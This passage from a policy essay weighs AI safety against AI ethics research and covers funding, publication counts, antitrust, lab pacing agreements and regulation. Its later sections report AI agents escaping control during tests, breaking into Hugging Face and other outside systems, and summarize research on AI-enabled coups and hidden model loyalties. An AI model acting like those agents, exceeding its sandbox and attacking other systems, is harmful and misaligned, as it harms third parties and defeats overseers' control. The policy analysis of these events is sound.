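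Spending is also a poor measure of need. The TAKE IT DOWN Act costs the government little because platforms have to do most of the work. Technical safety research is expensive partly because it uses a lot of computing power and competes for staff with companies that pay some people millions of dollars a year. Coefficient gave Resolution, a new alignment organization, $160 million, 320 times what Humanity AI gave the DAIR Institute, but the difference in the amount of work will be much smaller. Neither sum measures what the next dollar would achieve.

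### How many papers?

The comparison should also include researchers' time, which is easier to measure by counting papers than hours. But the number of papers depends heavily on what qualifies as AI safety.

The widest definition of AI safety research comes from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. This total includes research on present harms, since ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable topics in its count. Even so, people sometimes cite such figures as evidence that catastrophic risk is neglected.

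For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms included "reward hacking" (a system exploiting a flaw in how its developers score it) and "corrigibility" (a system not resisting correction or shutdown). They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

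The two fields look equal in size on that count, but *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers (4,226 against 2,182) at ten conferences over the same years. Silva defines safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ethics covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and includes most research on bias in language models. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, then to reread the likely candidates and check that safety or ethics was a main concern.

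| Who counted | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4 percent |
| *Brainrot* | Leading machine-learning and language conferences, 2025 | Over 2,000 | About 12 percent |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 | 2.8 percent |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | About 2 percent |

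*Brainrot* (2026) reports a higher share for safety than Silva does for the same year because it uses a broader definition, in which the largest topic is "information hazards". It puts safety's share in 2022 at about 9 percent, while a narrower count of the three main machine-learning conferences puts it at 1 percent. Combining the 2022 figure from the narrower count with the 2025 figure from *Brainrot* would show a twelvefold rise, mostly because of the change in definition.

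"Safety" is also a misleading name for the catastrophe column. In Silva's count, 72 percent of safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 have control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk as their main topic. Interpretability could help detect a deceptive model or explain why a model rejected a job applicant. Conference counts also miss much of the catastrophe research, because it appears only in preprints and blog posts.

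The number of papers also doesn't closely track funding. For the narrower count of three conferences, checkers looked at affiliations and acknowledgments in about 2,300 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Only about 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organization or funder on the checkers' list, and 120 credited Open Philanthropy. The check missed some links, but university salaries and public grants presumably paid for much of the rest. A threefold rise in Coefficient's giving therefore needn't mean three times as many papers.

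### Do the two fields engage with each other?

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field, from never mentioning it to making it the central topic, and how far the paper combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems, and 32 set out to discredit the other side.

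Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which is too strong for most of these papers. A researcher writing about fairer credit scoring may have no reason to discuss loss of control. A citation study would be useful, especially if it looked only at problems the fields share, such as how to supervise automated decisions. If safety researchers working on supervision never cited earlier ethics research on it, they might be repeating work that somebody had already paid for.

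Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. The most prolific 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, that share was still 52.9 percent, so a few prolific authors would dominate the links even if the fields weren't divided. More than half of these prolific authors had also published papers that matched terms from both lists. The fields are separate, but less so than the 83.1 percent figure alone would lead one to think.

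### Did ethics research shrink?

Silva's yearly counts are the best available test of whether safety research has crowded out ethics research. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. Over the same period, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69 and stayed at 5 to 7 percent of ethics research.

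The main evidence that safety research is crowding out ethics research comes from the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2 percent of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4 percent. Silva's totals imply that ethics made up roughly 3 percent of papers there in 2020 to 2022 and between 4 and 5 percent in 2023 to 2025. The fall in 2025 therefore looks like a small dip after a rise, though it could be the start of a decline. Another two years of counts would show which it is.

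Classification errors could hide or create a change of this size. When a second language model repeated part of the work, it agreed with the first on 85 percent of decisions about whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was central enough to count, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The counts also can't show how fast ethics research would have grown if safety research had stayed small.

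Tracking individual authors in Roytburg and Miller's data would help test whether safety has drawn researchers away from present harms. Researchers could check what people who published only ethics papers in 2020 to 2022 went on to publish in 2024 and 2025. If many had switched to safety and others hadn't replaced them, critics would have good evidence of such a shift. If most new safety authors had previously worked on image recognition or robotics, the growth in safety research would have come mainly from elsewhere in AI.

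### Did funders cut grants for present harms?

The AI governance researcher who compared Google searches in 2023 also gathered records of grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups that work on present harms. One of the groups, AI for the People, campaigns for racial justice in technology. The last column extends the record to 2026, using the Ford Foundation's version of the Humanity AI announcement.

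| Recipient | Ford | MacArthur | Humanity AI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $210,000 in 2019; $200,000 in 2020; $570,000 over five years from 2021; $1.33 million over three years from August 2023 | $500,000 over two years from 2023 | Not in the first round |
| AI for the People | $300,000 in 2021 | $200,000 over two years from 2021; $350,000 over two years from 2023 | Not in the first round |
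| DAIR Institute | $1 million over three years from 2021; $1.1 million over two years from August 2023 | $1 million over two years from 2021 | $500,000 |

Ford's August 2023 grants came after the extinction statement and were larger per year than its earlier ones. The Algorithmic Justice League's new grant was about $443,000 a year, compared with $114,000 for its 2021 grant. DAIR's rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. MacArthur also increased its yearly support for AI for the People, but it may have decided on that grant before extinction became a major topic.

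DAIR's row in the table is less encouraging with both funders included. In 2022, its grants from Ford and MacArthur totaled about $833,000 a year. By early 2025, only Ford's $550,000 a year remained, unless MacArthur had given another grant after the researcher made the table. Even a real fall wouldn't show that concern about catastrophe had drawn the money away, since a foundation may give a new organization extra money to get started.

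The 2026 column has similar limits. DAIR and the AI Now Institute each received $500,000. The other two groups in the table were not among the first recipients, but Ford and MacArthur could still be supporting them directly, and they could apply to the open call. Ford's three-year grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was due to end in August 2026, so Ford's decision on whether to renew it will be more informative. The table also includes only well-known groups, so it would miss a small organization that lost its only grant in 2024.

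Pledges for present harms have grown too. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million over an unspecified period, and two years later Humanity AI's founders promised $500 million. If the second pledge includes unspent money from the first, the increase is smaller than it looks.

The largest safety funder and the largest funders of work on present harms mostly draw on separate fortunes. Coefficient's giving would have reduced Ford's grants only if Ford had changed its own priorities, and there is no sign of that in the three groups' grants. Causes do compete within Coefficient, whose chief executive acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. Even so, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient raised its 2026 support for the health and poverty charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, a one-off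 increase. Its AI safety grants were also growing that year.

The two sides are more likely to compete for donors who have not yet chosen a cause. Coefficient's chief executive expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. An early employee of an AI company who gives $10 million to alignment research might otherwise have given it to a group fighting biased hiring software, given it to a university, or kept it. If the group would have received it, work on present harms would have lost $10 million to catastrophe work, although no foundation had cut a grant. Advisers such as Longview could help show how often this happens by recording which causes new donors were considering before receiving advice, and publishing the results without names.

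## Deciding whether corporate concentration should come first

A few AI companies are the source of much of the new money that may soon fund work on present harms and on catastrophic risks. They also build the leading models, employ many of the people who study the models' dangers, and lobby on the laws that would govern them. Some critics of warnings about extinction think this concentration of power is the main danger, and want governments to confront it before planning for AI that escapes human control.

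### The argument about power

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". The institute argues that the public can't hold the industry accountable while companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta reshape the markets and institutions that everyone else depends on. In her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, attributed recent advances in AI mainly to the data and computing power that a few companies had gathered. She warned that academics who relied on those companies for both would find it hard to criticize them.

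Lina Khan worries about both AI catastrophe and corporate concentration. She put the chance of AI doom at 15 percent, and as FTC chair she told a conference in April 2024 that AI companies had no exemption from the laws against collusion, monopolization and fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Not ‘Dazzled’ by AI Companies’ Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*.

The case for dealing with corporate concentration first is that concentration makes other problems harder to solve. A hospital with ten possible suppliers of scoring software can insist on an audit, but it has much less leverage if all ten rent the same underlying model. However, small companies also sell biased hiring software, and swindlers need only a free voice-cloning tool, so breaking up Google would not help the people they harm.

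### Where control gathers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that some layers of the AI supply chain have only one or a few important sellers. A company that controls one layer can charge companies in the layers above it more, or favour its own products there.

| Layer | Leading companies |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia has more than half the market for graphics processors in data centres |
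| Cloud computing | Amazon 29 percent, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent of world spending, third quarter of 2025 |
| Data | Google handled nearly 90 percent of US searches in 2020 |
| Models | Anthropic 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent of business spending on language models, 2025 |
| Distribution | Hugging Face hosts over three million models and has 18 million users |

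The chip and Hugging Face figures come from The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), the cloud shares from Synergy Research Group, and the search share from a federal court. The model shares are the least reliable, because they come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic.

The companies in these layers also own parts of one another. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and shares its revenue until 2030. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft as separate competitors therefore overstates the competition between them.

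The evidence on whether concentration raises prices is mixed. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs in its 2025 financial year, which suggests considerable power over its customers. But the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in two years, according to Stanford's AI Index, so model developers were evidently competing hard.

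Dependence is easier to show. OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. OpenAI said it couldn't be sure SpaceX would respect their contract. Programmers who had built their work around OpenAI's models in Cursor had no say in either decision.

The companies' money also goes into elections. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Data labellers and rejected job applicants have no comparable sums to spend on either side.

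Accountability can suffer even when a company invites scrutiny. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its safety practices for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report problems unless someone other than Anthropic decides whether to renew the contract.

### Do warnings protect the companies that issue them?

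Economists have long suspected established companies of welcoming regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies his theory to AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leading companies warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
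2. They propose tests, audits or licences to prevent it.
3. Compliance costs much the same for every developer, so it weighs most heavily on small ones.
4. Potential rivals give up or never start, and the leading companies keep their customers.

The third step depends on how legislators draft the rule. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's heaviest frontier duties do, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest company covered pays about 1 percent. Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller developers, as Lawfare notes. Even with a revenue threshold, a start-up that adapts a large company's open model may lose access to it if the rule discourages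 the large company from releasing it.

Some of the companies' lobbying contradicts the theory. SB 1047 applied only to the most expensive models, so it should have suited the incumbents, but several of them fought it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses much of the industry of abandoning its earlier support for regulation when this narrow bill appeared. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

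That record looks more like an effort to shape the rules and avoid expensive ones than an attempt to shut out rivals. Calo expected something similar when he predicted vague white papers and workshops. Influencing the rules this way is still a form of capture, because companies that help write a weak law may also prevent a stronger one.

Anthropic fits Stigler's theory better. It gave the amended SB 1047 cautious support and endorsed SB 53. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to call the proposal an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to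 slow and is preparing to go public.

An honest company that feared catastrophe would support the same bills, so supporting them doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives. Support for rules that hurt a company more than its rivals would be more revealing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Such limits might hurt the leading laboratory most, because it has the most to gain from automated research, but they could also stop a second-place laboratory from catching up. Legislators should ask for the estimated effect on each company before they decide which outcome is more likely.

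Capture is most likely when only some business models can satisfy a rule. If a law required developers to monitor every user, for example, a company that rents out its model could comply, but one that lets people download it could not. Even if a company would benefit from such a rule, its warning could still be true. Legislators would have to ask independent experts about the danger and look for a rule that addresses it without favouring one kind of developer.

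### What antitrust enforcement has achieved

Merger review is the simplest antitrust tool, because a government can act before two companies combine. Nvidia gave up a $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers instead of buying the company. Such a deal can give the buyer much of what a purchase would, and may be harder to challenge under merger rules.

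Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the Justice Department has examined the Groq deal and asked whether Nvidia gave customers larger allocations of AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Tying sales this way could let Nvidia use a product customers can't do without to win a market where it still has competition.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers could continue using other companies' chips on the platform. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. The Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two people quoted in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging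 Face, sources say*. The department often asks such questions without suing. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

Investigators can also study a market without accusing anyone. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue and some say over the developers' decisions, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' computing services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The report was useful evidence, but it did not require any company to change a contract.

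Lawsuits can change contracts, though slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024. A year later he barred exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine, browser and Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. Both sides appealed. In a separate case, another judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the market for advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange.

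The European Union tries to avoid such delays with its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance. For instance, they may not rank their own products above rivals' in search results. The law covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no separate category for AI models. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face these duties. The act's record therefore still mostly concerns phones, online shops and social networks.

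### The FTC's safety inquiry

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but over risks to consumers rather than antitrust concerns. The agency confirmed the investigation in September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes it from the earlier study of cloud partnerships. The two are easy to confuse because the FTC enforces both competition law and consumer protection law.

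Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the FTC's inquiry to scrutiny of AI security incidents. The attack on Hugging Face can't have prompted the inquiry, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, as NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the agency also plans to examine METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. An adviser shouldn't count the inquiry as progress against concentration unless it produces evidence about competition.

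### Can rivals agree to slow down?

People who fear corporate concentration usually want more competitors, which people who fear catastrophe may oppose. In a 2013 model of a race to build powerful AI, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that extra teams could raise the chance of disaster, especially if taking risks mattered more than skill.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure. Suppose two laboratories would each earn $10 billion if both slowed down. If only one slowed, it would earn $2 billion and its rival $15 billion. If both raced, they would earn $6 billion each. Whatever its rival does, each laboratory earns more by racing, yet both would earn more if they agreed to slow down than if they both raced.

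Antitrust lawyers are suspicious because those figures would also describe a price-fixing cartel. The companies gain from the agreement in both cases, but the public gains only if the slower pace prevents enough harm to outweigh later or more expensive products.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this coordination was legally difficult and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

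The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the kind of safety defence that labs might make. Engineers who had banned competitive bidding argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition was the danger.

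David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he thinks agreements to prevent catastrophe promote competition and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have made their position worse by talking about slowing down, since any delay would have been a side effect if they had agreed on safety tests instead.

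Opponents of an antitrust exemption mostly accept cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a way to hold safety talks without one. Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and needed no waiver to do so.

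Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sensibly distinguishes sharing safety information from discussing commercial plans. Under a 2014 policy, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning could cover a flaw in a model or an attempt to misuse it. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are much closer to the decisions on which companies are supposed to compete.

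The law on collaboration between competitors has been less clear since December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on it. They had not replaced them by July 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of prosecution may deter even joint testing that would plainly help. New guidelines would reassure companies, but they couldn't stop private lawsuits. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

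A legislature can avoid most of this conflict by setting the pace itself. If a law limited every frontier developer's automated research, companies could obey it without making a private agreement. Amodei calls regulation the most effective method because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. The government would still have to measure the pace, and nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its computers are training a successor model or answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside several rival companies, under rules that stop them from passing one company's plans to another.

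Competition policy can also work without changing the number of frontier developers. Fair access to cloud services and model-sharing platforms would help companies that build medical or teaching tools on existing models. Other remedies could intensify the race among frontier developers. For example, the search data Google has to share might help OpenAI. Antitrust agencies should therefore consider who would receive the data and what they would build with it.

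### When concentration leads to catastrophe

Having only a few frontier developers makes them easier to inspect, but it also gives a few people control over systems that could be extremely dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes one such danger. Anyone seizing a country has so far needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did that work, a small group could take power with far less help. The risk would grow if the systems were loyal to one leader, if a developer had hidden such a loyalty in them, or if a few people had sole access to the most powerful ones. An irreversible takeover would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

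A different danger arises when hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on one model, because a single hidden flaw or successful attack could affect them all at once. Keeping a second supplier would help, provided it doesn't use the same model or data centres.

Concentration should come first where delay would make it much harder to undo. This applies to the Hugging Face purchase, because Nvidia could own the platform by the middle of 2027 and a court might take years to separate them. It also applies to a law that gives one company permanent control over safety tests. A legislature can regulate biased hiring software and sexual deepfakes whatever the market looks like, so those rules don't have to wait for either decision. For frontier models, an adviser can recommend rules that also limit the power of the people in charge, such as requiring several people to approve any change to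 a model's instructions and letting outside inspectors look for hidden loyalties.

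## Checking whether a focus on present harms weakens preparation for catastrophe

Inspecting AI models for hidden loyalties helps only if the inspections begin before somebody exploits such a loyalty. Some people who fear a catastrophe worry that attention to present harms delays such early work. This reverses the argument that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

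The argument is that officials who set catastrophic risk aside as speculative may start preparing too late, and a bad enough catastrophe may leave nobody a second attempt. Preparation takes years because legislators have to pass rules and agencies have to hire people who understand the models. Politicians also gain more from helping victims voters can see than from averting a disaster that then never happens.

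Price supports parts of this case. He points out that people can't learn to manage a new risk by trial and error. He also notes that NASA at least had institutions whose job was to assess the engineers' warnings about *Challenger*, while AI has few such institutions. He cites the argument that early decisions about a technology can narrow later choices. But, as in his reply to *Nature*, he wants governments to deal with both present and catastrophic risks.

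Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that governments prepare too little for catastrophe. Showing that a focus on present harms is to blame would require a case in which work on those harms took time, money or votes away from preparation.

### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence on the politics of preparation comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the presidential vote from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent on relief after a disaster, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

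Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. The standard error for the $7 estimate implies a range of about $1.60 to $13, and even the low end would repay the cost. The $7 is also an average, so the next dollar may save less.

The researchers doubt that shortsightedness explains why voters ignored preparedness spending. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters seemed to respond to who received the money. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, did not.

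The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the usual lesson that voters reward relief more than preparedness, and says legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. Both findings could be true if voters value preparedness but don't know which politicians funded it, in which case legislators could win votes by telling them.

### How far the comparison holds

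The finding about direct payments limits how far the study supports the claim that focusing on present harms weakens preparation for catastrophe. A deepfake law or an audit of hiring software doesn't pay anyone directly, so the study gives little reason to expect voters to reward either more than a rule on frontier models. Compensation for fraud victims or displaced workers would be closer to disaster relief.

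The spending figures don't show relief taking money from preparedness either. Between the 1988 and 2000 election cycles, relief rose from $5.00 to $34.50 per person after inflation, and preparedness also rose slightly, from $1.41 to $1.59. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters then fell to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle, apparently because the government had shifted its focus to preparing for terrorism.

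One detail supports the reverse argument. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis had shifted to relief partly because critics of the response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims. Critics of AI policy who focus on present victims could have a similar effect.

Nobody can apply the $15 figure to AI, because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate what preparation saves. This lack of evidence probably makes it even harder to win support for preparation. On the other hand, AI had become a major election issue by November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, and voters also passed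 more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so the poll can't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophe.

### The agents that got out

Events in 2026 test this more directly. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The same month, Anthropic said its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

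OpenAI later told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

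Some legal duties already applied under California's SB 53. The safety plans it requires must cover models that large developers use only internally, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* lists autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents that companies must report. But the law may not clearly cover a test that goes wrong. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models under training or evaluation for attempts to get past another organization's security. The request suggests that the law did not already plainly require such monitoring.

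New York's frontier law had not yet taken effect, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The federal government had even less in place. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, but OpenAI was still testing one of the models in the Hugging Face attack and had not released it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments:

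- The companies will monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works and fix any problems.
- Outside auditors will assess the controls independently.
- An independent committee of each company's board will review the audits and enforce repairs.

These commitments address the July failure quite directly, because they cover training as well as released products, but nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord could still matter in court, since Arnold &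 Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. One executive order that Trump signed the same day is binding on federal agencies, but it mainly requires them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack that drew attention to the bill began inside a test and involved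 an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

Other proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A Senate draft would give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

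### Did present harms cause the gap?

Congress's record looks more like a struggle to regulate AI at all than a choice to help present victims instead of preparing for catastrophe. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, but bills to help workers adjust to AI were still pending in November 2026, along with the frontier bills. If present harms had used up Congress's time, it would probably have passed more laws to address them, although failed bills take up time too.

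White House opposition is a better-documented cause. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of agreement in September to Trump's continued resistance to regulation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that Vice President Vance, at the signing of the industry accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House also opposed Utah's HB 286, which covered both child protection and frontier models, so the bill's failure set back both efforts.

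Companies and their investors also resisted. Jacobs reports that Andreessen Horowitz thought SB 53's approach could slow innovation, and that the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, warned it could discourage start-ups. States also have money at stake. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives officials a reason to be lenient with both companies, although it didn't stop the state from suing OpenAI.

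Opponents of regulation also cite rivalry with China. Senator Ted Cruz has said that separate state rules would make the United States less competitive with China, and he would presumably say the same of a state law on bias. Disbelief in catastrophe probably adds to the opposition, but it is harder to document, because a legislator who finds the risk far-fetched can vote against a bill and give its cost as the reason.

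### Would ordinary law have been enough?

Someone who prioritizes present harms can reply that the break-ins were present harms. Hugging Face was a victim, and people can object to one company's software attacking another company without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, rejected talk of "rogue" AI because the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

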